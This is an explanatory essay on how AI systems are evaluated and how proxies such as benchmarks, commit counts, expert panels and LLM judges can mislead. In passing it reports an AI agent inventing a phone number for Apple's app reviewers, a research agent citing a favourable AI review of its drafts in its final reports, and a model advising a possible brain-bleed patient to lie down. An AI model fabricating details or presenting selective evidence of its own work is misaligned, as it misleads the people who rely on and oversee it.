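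Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios, listed the conditions that a reasonable person might consider. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

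| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. If about a third of the people with a model named a relevant condition, that ratio means about 47% of the control group did.

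In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, well below the 95% they achieved when given the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out information the model needed. Participants were also only slightly better than chance at choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right, and 38.7% of the conditions in participants' final answers were right.

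But the models were partly to blame. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. A model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A test that presents each scenario in one standard wording would probably miss this inconsistency.

The 94.9% figure was therefore a fair result for a model with a complete description and no patient to talk to, but it is misleading as evidence that the public will get good advice. Exam questions had the same weakness. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from a standard medical benchmark. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored over 80% while people using it were right less than 20% of the time.

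Simulated patients were a more realistic proxy but did little better. The researchers replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient and asked another model for help. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. They were also oddly uniform, choosing the right course of action in either all ten attempts or none for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. Their results weakly predicted the scenarios in which real people would struggle to choose what to do, but did not predict those in which people would struggle to name conditions.

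Part of the gap in naming conditions may come from the scoring. An answer counted as right if it included at least one relevant condition, which favours longer lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. They were also paid £2.25 to role-play, so we don't know how people with real symptoms would behave.

The models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users will benefit. A newer model could help users more by asking better questions, even without more medical knowledge.

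### Research graded by the people who had done it

There is no test suite for the quality of a research paper, and peer review is a noisy substitute. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If each committee accepts 25% of the papers, then half of the disagreements, or 12.5% of all papers, are papers that only the first committee accepts. The second committee therefore rejects half of the papers that the first accepts.

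A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the successes, much as companies could publish only the best of their private versions on Chatbot Arena. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both problems. They gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished research paper and asked the paper's authors to review the result. These authors had spent months on the question, and the agent could not look up their answer.

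They did this for two papers submitted to NeurIPS, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about how to detect when a model's data no longer resembles the data it was built for. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional money for computing. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave its papers a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections. They criticised the choice of data, conclusions that did not follow from the experiments, and writing so dense that it was hard to tell what the agent had found.

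The agent did much better at engineering. It ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem without help, although nine of the eleven colleagues who made a prediction beforehand expected it to get stuck. Automatic benchmarks for AI research mostly test this kind of work, where an agent has to improve a known number. Given the two case studies, it is risky to infer from an engineering score that a system can choose a good question, or recognise that an approach has failed and start again. Neither study shows that the benchmarks are wrong about engineering itself.

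The set-up may have contributed to the failure. The agent had to produce a paper and could not report that it had found nothing worth publishing. A software bug also forced the system to restart its session 14 times in one run and five in the other. A larger budget would probably not have helped, because each run used less than half of its model budget. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one study with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, found better data, and otherwise failed in similar ways. The researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research.

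Another proxy, an AI reviewer, seemed to agree with the experts. The agent regularly sent it drafts, and it never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. It raised many of the authors' objections, but listed them among minor complaints and usually gave a "weak reject" where the authors gave a lower rating. It is hard to tell from this agreement whether the reviewer can judge quality, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about both papers. The researchers would need to test it on good papers to find out. A different AI reviewing tool recommended acceptance for early drafts, and the agent cited this in its final reports.

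Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors knew that an AI had written what they were reviewing. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the lead researchers have publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself without people, which they disclose as a possible bias. The researchers released the reviews and the agent's logs for others to check, except for material that would reveal the still-private paper. I find the low marks convincing for these two papers, mainly because the faults were so basic. We don't yet know whether the result would hold for less original research, or for models released since.

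### More code and a few more releases

In the patch and research studies, people judged particular pieces of work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied whether a measure of activity still tracks what programmers finish. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. A *commit* is a saved set of related changes, and a *release* is a version packaged for people to use.

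| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three generations of AI tools (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Proposed changes sent for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. A manager who used commits as a proxy for finished software would badly overestimate the gain, because developers now make more than twice as many commits per release as before. The commits may be just as good as before, but AI tools have sped up coding more than later steps such as review.

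Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with an economic model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage, *A*, with human effort, *H*. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. For a single stage that gives both equal weight (my simplification), output is

*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *A* and *H* both start at 1, so does *Y*. If *A* then rises to 2.8 while human effort stays the same, *Y* rises to only 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise *Y* to just 1.26, because human effort would still limit it.

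The study was not randomised, and developers may adopt AI tools just when they are about to start a burst of work. The researchers tried to rule this out by matching people on recent activity and checking that non-AI tools did not produce the same effect.

Researchers have had trouble measuring the effects of newer AI tools with randomised trials. In METR's trial from early 2025, experienced developers took longer with AI, although the leading models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own. By February 2026 METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but it called its new data unreliable. Many developers had declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and those developers may well be the ones who gain most from it.

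Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people were using the new software, since the number of releases does not measure quality either. They examined four places where people get apps, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps attracted almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet. The researchers could not tell which, because their only evidence of quality was ratings and downloads.

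## Do people come to mistake the number for the thing?

A manager who sees her team's commits nearly triple may remember that commits are not finished software and ask about releases, or she may start to treat the number of commits as the team's output. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, named the second habit *surrogation*, which means acting as though a measure were the construct it represents. For example, a firm that wants satisfied customers may run a survey, and its managers may come to think that raising the survey score is the same as satisfying customers.

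Someone who surrogates mistakes the number for the thing it measures, whereas the participants in Chang and colleagues' experiments gave numbers extra weight because they were easy to compare.

### Paid by the measure

In two experiments, Choi and colleagues compared people whose pay depended on a single measure of a strategy with people whose pay depended on several measures of the same strategy. Surrogation was more common with a single measure. The researchers had predicted this from a theory of *attribute substitution*, which holds that people often replace a hard question with an easier one without noticing. For example, someone asked whether customers are satisfied might instead answer whether the satisfaction score went up. When several measures disagree, it is harder to mistake any one of them for the answer.

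Results like this are hard to interpret because people also chase a measure for the money. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 online participants to imagine running a city's water treatment plant. They chose among nine ways of cutting costs, all within the safety limits but potentially harmful to water quality. Half received a fixed payment, and half received a bonus of 20% of the savings. On a scale where higher numbers meant more surrogation, the average choice was 4.6 with fixed pay and 7.0 with the bonus, a difference of about one standard deviation. Describing the city council as rigid or flexible about savings made no significant difference. But a participant who understood that savings were not the plant's only purpose, and wanted the bonus, would have made the same choice.

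Choi and colleagues' results help to separate the two explanations. Participants still tended to favour the measure when the researchers removed the incentive or changed it so that maximising the measure left them worse off. Paul Black and colleagues later found that managers can treat a measure as the thing it represents merely because they see it, even if it has no special role in their pay.

People may also come to mistake a measure for the thing it measures because they have already been acting on it. Bentley (2019), in *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation Through Narrative Reporting*, found that people distorted their decisions less, and surrogated less, when they could explain those decisions in words, even though nobody could verify the explanations. A person who has spent a year chasing a score may be uncomfortable thinking that it means little, and so come to value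 it more. The effect was larger among people who strongly prefer to be consistent, which fits this explanation. The experiments did not involve AI developers, but the result is a reason for caution when a team vouches for a benchmark it has worked hard to beat.

The best-known business example may not be mainly about surrogation. Michael Harris and Bill Tayler, one of the researchers behind the 2012 experiments, discuss the American bank Wells Fargo in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald. The bank's employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent while pursuing a strategy of "cross-selling", or selling each customer more products. An executive may have mistaken the number of accounts per customer for the closeness of the bank's relationship with that customer. The employees who opened the accounts can hardly have made that mistake, because they knew the customers had not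 asked for them.

*Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business*, a reply published by MIT Sloan Management Review in collaboration with the technology company TCS, compares blaming metrics for such failures to blaming speedometers for drunk driving. It argues that leaders should answer for the metrics they impose. That is a good reply about fraud but a less convincing one about surrogation, because a manager who has stopped distinguishing the measure from the goal doesn't know there is anything to correct.

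### When the measure replaces the aim

People can also know exactly what a number leaves out and still end up caring mostly about the number. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this *value capture*. In his account, a person whose values are rich and subtle, or still developing, enters a setting that offers a simplified and usually quantified version of them, which comes to dominate her reasoning about what to do. For example, someone buys a fitness tracker to become healthier and ends up pursuing step counts. She may know that steps are not the same as health, but she has stopped asking what kind of health she wanted and whether swimming might have served it better.

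Nguyen mainly objects that such a person has outsourced part of her deliberation. An institution usually chooses a measure that works across many people and places, so the measure cannot fit the details of her life. He contrasts this with games, where players also adopt simple goals and clear scores. A chess player can want nothing but checkmate for an hour and then stop wanting it, but a score that determines someone's salary or reputation is much harder to put aside.

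Simplification can also help. A person with a vague wish to exercise may do nothing until the tracker gives her a target, and she may be glad to have the target instead. Nguyen's argument is strongest when the person would reject the simplified aim if she thought about it, or when nothing prompts her to think about it any more.

Law school rankings provide detailed evidence of how a public number can change both aims and institutions. The magazine U.S. News & World Report has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. Wendy Espeland, who helped develop the idea of commensuration, and fellow sociologist Michael Sauder interviewed deans, other administrators, professors and students about the rankings' effects. They published the results in the article *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) and the book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016).

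The ranking formula included the median score of entering students on the LSAT, the law school admission test. A school with 101 new students that wants a median of 160 needs 51 students with at least 160, and the scores of the other 50 make no difference. An applicant with 159 then helps the median no more than one with 145, but the school may offer a scholarship to one with 160. Espeland and Sauder found that schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high scores. Some put weaker applicants in part-time programmes, which the magazine did not count at the time. Schools also spent heavily on brochures for the professors at other schools who filled in the magazine's reputation survey.

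Some of the changes made the ranking look more accurate. Few survey respondents knew every school well, so a school's last rank could influence its next reputation score. Strong applicants also preferred highly ranked schools, so those schools ended up with stronger students. The schools partly came to resemble their ranks, whereas Goodhart's law describes a measure that drifts away from what it is meant to capture when it is under pressure.

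Many of the administrators thought the ranking was a poor measure of a law school, so they were not surrogating. They followed it because applicants, employers and university presidents did. Value capture better describes what happened to many applicants. An applicant would otherwise have to decide how much she cares about cost, location, scholarship or a career in legal aid, but the ranking seems to settle the question by identifying "the best school I can get into." It is also difficult for any one school to leave the ranking. When Yale and Harvard stopped supplying data in 2022, the magazine kept ranking them using public information, though it also revised its formula.

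### From correlations to a thing called intelligence

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether they made a similar mistake with intelligence. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and even to be better at telling musical pitches apart. He proposed that every test draws on one general factor, *g*, together with something specific to that test. If all scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a person's score on test *i* is

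*x*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ*g* + *e*ᵢ

where *λ*ᵢ, the test's *loading*, is how strongly it reflects *g*, and *e*ᵢ is the specific part. If the specific parts are unrelated to *g* and to one another, the correlation between tests *i* and *j* is *λ*ᵢ*λ*ⱼ. Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 should therefore have correlations of 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40.

A psychologist can also calculate a test's loading on *g* from the correlations between tests, without observing *g*. Multiplying the first test's correlations with the other two tests, then dividing by the correlation between those two, gives 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81, which is the square of the first test's loading. With four or more tests, the correlations must satisfy further equations if the model is correct, so the data can contradict it.

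But in 1916 another British psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed that many small, independent abilities could produce the same pattern as a single ability. Suppose each test draws on a random share of them, *p*ᵢ. The expected correlation between two tests is then √(*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ), because they partly use the same abilities. Shares of 81%, 64% and 25% again give correlations of 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. In Thomson's version, *g* only summarizes how much the tests overlap.

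In 1923 the American psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. He meant this as a provisional definition, to use until further observation allowed a better one, though people often quote it as a joke or a confession. The definition makes no claim about anything beyond the test, so a tester who adopts it cannot then say that a low scorer lacks intelligence in the everyday sense.

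In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused intelligence testers of *reification*, treating a statistical summary as a thing in the head. His technical argument relied on the work of Louis Thurstone, an American psychologist of the 1930s. Factor analysis, the method that grew out of Spearman's work, is a little like drawing axes through a cloud of points. Spearman's first axis, the general factor, ran through the middle of all the tests. Thurstone rotated the axes so that each ran close to a cluster, such as the verbal tests or the spatial ones. The rotated axes described the data equally well, but the general factor disappeared. Because the factor existed under one choice of axes and not another, Gould concluded that researchers had not discovered it in the brain.

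The psychologist John Carroll replied that Thurstone's separate factors are themselves correlated, so a general factor reappears one level up. Carroll had reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results, and the positive correlations between scores on different mental tests are among the best-replicated findings in psychology. The general factor is also useful for predicting school achievement. In a 2007 study of more than 70,000 English children, Ian Deary and colleagues found that a general factor at age 11 correlated at 0.81 with overall achievement in national examinations at 16. Predictions of job performance are weaker, and a 2022 review by Paul Sackett and colleagues cut the usual estimate of the correlation from about 0.5 to about 0.3.

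These findings show that test scores are not meaningless, but they don't settle whether *g* is a single thing. Scores would also predict examination results if they reflected many overlapping abilities, as Thomson proposed. Similarly, a consumer price index can help to predict wage demands even though it combines many separate prices. Gould's argument from rotation doesn't settle the question either. It shows that the correlations do not require a common cause, but there may still be one.

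### One number for a machine

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index relies on much the same assumption as Spearman's model. It gives each AI model one number for capability and each benchmark a number for difficulty, and assumes that a score depends on the gap between them:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model scores 50% when *C* equals *D*. A single index omits little information if models that do well on one benchmark generally do well on the others. But it hides a great deal about a model with uneven abilities, because a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at software engineering can have the same *C* as one that is moderate at both.

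Language models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, in which the average correlation between tests was 0.73. One factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, and Ilić and Gignac called it "Artificial General Ability", with Spearman's *g* in mind.

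Kearns suspected that this factor was largely a stand-in for size. A language model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and larger models generally do better at most tasks. Developers know this number, whereas people have no comparable design setting. He analyzed the results of 4,395 models from a public leaderboard on 19 kinds of multiple-choice task, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 when he removed the effect of size.

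He then compared several statistical models of the scores. The simplest was Spearman's equation with five factors instead of one. A second used an S-shaped curve, because scores can't fall far below guessing or rise above 100%. For questions with four options, a rise from 85% to 95% counts on this curve as more than twice as large as a rise from 60% to 70%. His own version, the *structured capabilities model*, used the curve and also let size influence every factor.

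| Statistical model | Largest factor's share of common variance | Second factor's share |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, without size | 72% | 16% |
| Curve, without size | 41% | 37% |
| Curve, with size | 41% | 36% |

Kearns concludes that including size shows that the general factor is illusory. The table suggests otherwise, because the large factor had already split before he added size. Most of the change came from the curve. His measures of *parsimony*, which reward a good fit and penalise extra complexity, did favour including size, but the fit was slightly worse by other measures.

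Even a strong link with size would not show that a general ability is unreal. Children's vocabulary grows with age, but that does not make vocabulary only a proxy for age. Size may be one cause of a general ability, along with training data and methods. The three largest factors in Kearns's model all rise with size, so they are probably correlated with one another. Analyzing those correlations could reveal a general factor again, as Carroll found with Thurstone's factors.

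A prediction test gives more direct evidence of whether the factors are useful. Kearns left out one task at a time, estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18, and used the lowest 80% of results on the left-out task to predict the top 20%. He compared his method with principal component analysis, which also reduces many scores to a few numbers but doesn't account for errors specific to one task.

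| Basis for the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Size alone | 3.56 |
| Principal components | 1.47 |
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 |

The difference between the last two methods was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637). Kearns's method did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but a result at least that good would occur by chance about 18% of the time. About 70% of its average advantage came from a single task, which involved working out when somebody could have done something. Both methods did far better than model size alone, however, so their capability estimates contain a good deal of information that a parameter count does not.

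The thesis is more convincing about what evidence a capability claim needs. If a mathematics benchmark correlates with other mathematics benchmarks no more strongly than with a geography quiz, its scores are not evidence of a separate mathematical ability. Psychologists expect measures of the same construct to agree (*convergent* validity) and to agree more than measures of different constructs do (*discriminant* validity). The correlations also depend on which models researchers include. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and removed most of them, partly because many were near-duplicates, while Kearns kept nearly all of his. A general factor describes differences among the models in such a collection, so it can't show that any one of them has a single general ability.

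### What researchers choose to work on

A shared score also influences which problems researchers choose and what they count as a result. In *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, published on Meaningness, David Chapman, who worked in AI in the 1980s, complains that competition on benchmarks "encourages atheoretical tinkering, rather than science". The typical paper he describes applies a type of program to a type of task and reports the percentage correct. A higher figure the next year may be engineering progress if people want the task done, but it is scientific progress only if somebody knows what caused the improvement. A team can publish a record score without finding out, which would require varying both the program and the task systematically and trying quite different programs.

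Chapman's history of the field also shows the danger of too little testing. From the 1950s to the 1980s, AI researchers offered attractive explanations of how knowledge and reasoning work. They often tried a program on three small inputs, got the output they wanted, and drew conclusions about the mind. He now thinks nearly all of those theories were false, and it took decades to find out. So he wants researchers to run controlled experiments rather than give up tests and go back to arguing. A benchmark can be part of such an experiment. A researcher who removes one component of a program and reruns the benchmark learns something about what that component does.

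Shared targets have other advantages. Kearns points out that most benchmarks are public, so outsiders can repeat the measurements, and that they show researchers which problems remain unsolved. In his own work, he could use the leaderboard's results to study what its rankings meant because thousands of models had been run on the same tests. Speech recognition also made steady progress once its researchers shared tests.

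A whole field may follow a few people's choice of target. In 2021 Bernard Koch and colleagues found that AI research communities were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets, and that twelve institutions had introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of the uses they counted. If those datasets leave something out, researchers who work on it will find it harder to show progress. Chapman's complaint is most serious when nobody needs the benchmark's task for its own sake, because an unexplained gain is then neither science nor useful engineering.

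In September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with one of the two harnesses, OpenAI announced that the model "saturates" the benchmark. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, though it uses its puzzle games to steer research towards AGI and might have welcomed the score as proof that the effort had succeeded. Calling Astra AGI would have been hard to avoid if general intelligence were simply what ARC-AGI-3 tests, as in Boring's definition. But François Chollet, who created the first ARC test, wrote in 2024 that passing it would not amount to AGI. He expected people to recognise AGI when they could no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, a system that fails puzzles people find easy is not yet AGI, but after a perfect score the designers still have to look for new puzzles that it might fail.

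## Can evaluators avoid proxies, or only use them better?

New puzzles can replace a benchmark that AI systems have mastered, but a score on them is still a proxy. To avoid using a proxy, an evaluator needs competent people to judge the work itself. People already do this for some kinds of work.

### Borrowing existing judges

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad write full proofs, and officials called coordinators mark them. In 2025 the coordinators also marked proofs by AI systems, using the same criteria as for students. Google DeepMind's system solved five of the six problems perfectly and got 35 of the 42 points, a gold-medal score, as Luong and Lockhart report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). No exact-match grader could have marked these proofs. According to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks.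 What's Next?* (2026), the evaluation went smoothly and relied on a marking practice that people had refined over decades. Epoch AI suggests looking for similar practices elsewhere, for example by testing whether an AI system can win a short-story contest or publish a law review article.

The coordinators judged only the proofs and did not verify the system or process behind them, so outsiders have to rely on the company's account of how it produced them. OpenAI's model did not go through the official marking. According to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*, three former medallists marked its answers independently and agreed on the scores.

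Most work has no marking tradition like this. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues introduced CRUX, a collaboration that gives an AI agent one long, real task and studies in detail what it does. For the first task, an agent had to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes for about $25. Apple took ten days to approve the app, and most of the roughly $1,000 total went on the agent checking for news every five minutes. The agent needed help once, when it could not find login details that the researchers had already given it.

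A test like this avoids some problems with benchmarks. The researchers could help with incidental obstacles, such as CAPTCHAs. They also told the agent that it was in a test, because publishing an app shows that an agent can do it, whether or not it recognises the test. But they did not notice straight away that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. Apple also approved the app even though its sound switch didn't work, so even approval by an experienced reviewer is a proxy for an app's quality.

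A single run also can't show which of two agents is better, because luck may matter more than the difference between them. More runs would help, but experts take a long time to judge them. The later CRUX study of AI research covered only two papers because each review took experts days. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of decisions that business executives face, adds that evaluators gradually lose access to the experts who marked the first set of models. New experts would give different marks, so evaluators might have to repeat the whole study to compare new models with old ones.

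Experts also disagree. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of research reports written by AI systems, with five experts for each of ten pairs. Two experts who saw the same pair agreed only 58% of the time, when coin flips would agree 50% of the time. Suppose that each expert picks the better report with probability *a*, and that their mistakes are independent. Two experts then agree with probability

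*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.58

which gives *a* = 0.7. A majority of five such experts would be right about 84% of the time, at five times the cost. Adding experts doesn't help with mistakes that they all tend to make, such as preferring a polished report to a sound one.

### Checking a random sample

Willison (2025) quotes a rule from the AI researcher Andrew Ng that developers should fix an evaluation if a skilled human judge finds system A much better than system B but the evaluation doesn't score A much higher. Following this rule requires human verdicts on some items, but not all.

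*Prediction-powered inference* is a way to combine a few expert verdicts with many proxy scores. The corrected estimate is

mean proxy score on all items + mean of (expert − proxy) on the checked items

Suppose an AI system has written several thousand patches, and 60% of them pass their tests. Maintainers review a random 100, scoring 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". If tests are scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the maintainers' scores are on average 0.28 lower than the test scores for the same 100 patches, so the estimated acceptance rate for all the patches is 0.60 − 0.28 = 0.32.

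Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance of this estimate as

Var(proxy)/*N* + Var(expert − proxy)/*n*

where *N* is the number of items with only a proxy score and *n* is the number of checked items. With thousands of patches, the first term hardly matters. If the maintainers rejected 28 patches that had passed and accepted none that had failed, the variance of the difference is 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.20. The margin of error is then 1.96 × √(0.20/100), or about 0.09. If they rejected 33 that had passed and accepted 5 that had failed, the average difference would be the same but the margin would be about 0.11.

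The correction removes the bias of the tests but saves less work than we might expect. If the evaluator ignored the tests and used only the 100 verdicts, the margin would also be about 0.09. A refined version does better by starting from the experts' average and adding

*λ* × (mean proxy score on all items − mean proxy score on the checked items)

If the 100 patches passed the tests more often than the rest, they were probably slightly better than average, so this term lowers the estimate. The basic method sets *λ* to 1. In this example the best value is about 0.53, which reduces the margin to just under 0.08. With a very large number of test results, using the best *λ* multiplies the effective number of expert verdicts by 1/(1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the correlation between the proxy and the verdicts. Here that makes 100 verdicts as informative as about 146.

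The method works only if the sample is random, because maintainers who pick suspicious-looking patches to review will exaggerate the difference. Some newer methods, such as the one in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), let evaluators choose comparisons based on earlier results, but the evaluators have to account for how they chose. The corrected figure also depends on the experts' standards, and the maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the human patches.

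A correction goes out of date when the relation between proxy and verdict changes. The −0.28 correction describes one system's patches on one mix of tasks. If the developer trains the next version to pass more tests, the pass rate might rise to 80% while maintainers still accept 32% of patches. Applying the old correction would then give an estimated acceptance rate of 52%. The evaluator needs a fresh sample for every new system and whenever the tasks or the project's standards change.

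### Language models as judges

Expert verdicts are expensive, so many evaluators use a language model as the judge instead. OpenAI designed its GDPval benchmark for experts to grade, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that people commonly report results from an automatically graded version. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) popularized a method in which a model reads a question and two answers and picks the better one, or scores a single answer. Evaluators can also give the model a reference answer or a list of criteria.

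How well these judges agree with experts depends on how much the criteria leave to judgement. In *SecRespond* (2026), three language models and a security expert used the same detailed criteria to mark AI agents' responses to computer break-ins, and their scores correlated at 0.96. In *AppellateGen* (2026), which tests the writing of appeal judgments, correlations with legal experts ranged from 0.45 to 0.77 on four aspects of the text. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a language model and two experts rated how well AI agents designed experiments to tell hypotheses apart. The model's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.41 and 0.54, while the two experts' ratings correlated with each other at 0.73. With only 60 examples, the margins of error overlapped.

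Supporters of the method can point to cases where the judge does better than this. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that, on subjective tasks, good judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with one another. In *The Alien Space of Science*, the judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. If each expert is right 70% of the time, even a perfect judge would agree with them only 70% of the time, so 68% is impressive. But the confidence interval ran from 54% to 80%, and at 54% agreement, the judge would be right only 60% of the time.

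Headline agreement rates can also make judges look better than they are. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language models as judges in *Reliability without Validity*. On one set of chatbot answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human verdict 84.9% of the time, but its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. Chance explains only part of this drop, since 84.9% agreement on two equally common verdicts would give a kappa of about 0.70. The rest probably arises because the 84.9% excludes comparisons that people had called a tie.

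The study also found that the order of the answers influenced some judges. Qwen 3 8B chose the same position about 69% of the time, although it saw every pair in both orders. Its judgments were also highly repeatable, but as with the line count of patches, repeatability was not evidence of validity. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position preference. None of the 21 judges had much of a preference for longer answers, though this bias was a well-known problem with earlier judges.

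Other biases remain. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured twelve and found that even strong judges were susceptible to several. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, found that extra blank lines or spaces alone could change a judge's score, though they used only ten examples per test on most benchmarks. Judges may also favour their own writing. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites later work that links this preference to how familiar the text is, not only to which model wrote it. *SecRespond* found little sign of this preference.

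Evaluators can reduce some of these problems by showing each pair in both orders, using judges from several companies, and running each comparison several times. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which tested only OpenAI models, attributes 44.7% of the variance in scores to noise within the same judge. It estimates that a single run on 100 questions gets about 14 comparisons wrong, and that a majority vote over 11 runs gets about 5 wrong. Repetition reduces noise but not bias, and *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found no bias test in 36 of 49 studies.

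Expert checks can correct a judge's bias too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If a model is right with probability *θ*, the judge will pass a share

*p* = 0.9*θ* + 0.3(1 − *θ*)

If a judge passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, a model that is right 20% of the time scores 42%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The judge's scores are therefore too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. An evaluator who knows the judge's two error rates can recover a model's true accuracy *θ* from its score *p* as *θ* = (*p* − 0.3)/0.6. The divisor, called Youden's *J*, is the share of correct answers the judge passes minus the share of incorrect answers it passes.

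*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows why it is risky to estimate these rates once and use them for every model. Suppose a new model is right half the time but its mistakes are more persuasive, so the judge passes 40% of its incorrect answers. Its score rises by 5 points, and the old correction turns that into an error of about 8 points. If *J* were 0.2, the error would be 25 points. On biology questions, Fiedler found that one judge had a *J* of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In that subject, using the same correction for both models could lead an evaluator to conclude with high confidence that the better one is worse.

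A language model used as a judge is another proxy, and developers can optimise a system too strongly against it, as Gao and colleagues did with their reward models. Evaluators can sensibly use the judge on every item and have experts check a fresh random sample.

### Secret and renewed tests

Better grading doesn't help if a system has already seen the answers. Evaluators can keep their questions secret or regularly write new ones. But *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) counts even prior exposure to closely related knowledge as contamination, and secrecy can't prevent that exposure. Kapoor and colleagues warn that developers may train on tasks very similar to the hidden ones.

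One answer is to hide the whole subject of the test. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes puzzles from an undisclosed game. AI systems have improved at these puzzles, although developers probably did not train them on the game. This is fairly good evidence that some of their progress in reasoning carries over to unfamiliar problems.

Keeping a benchmark secret makes its mistakes harder to find. Because outside engineers could read SWE-bench's problems, they could discover that its tests reject good patches. With a secret benchmark, everyone has to trust the organisation that runs it, and the questions may stop being secret once the organisation sends them to a developer's servers.

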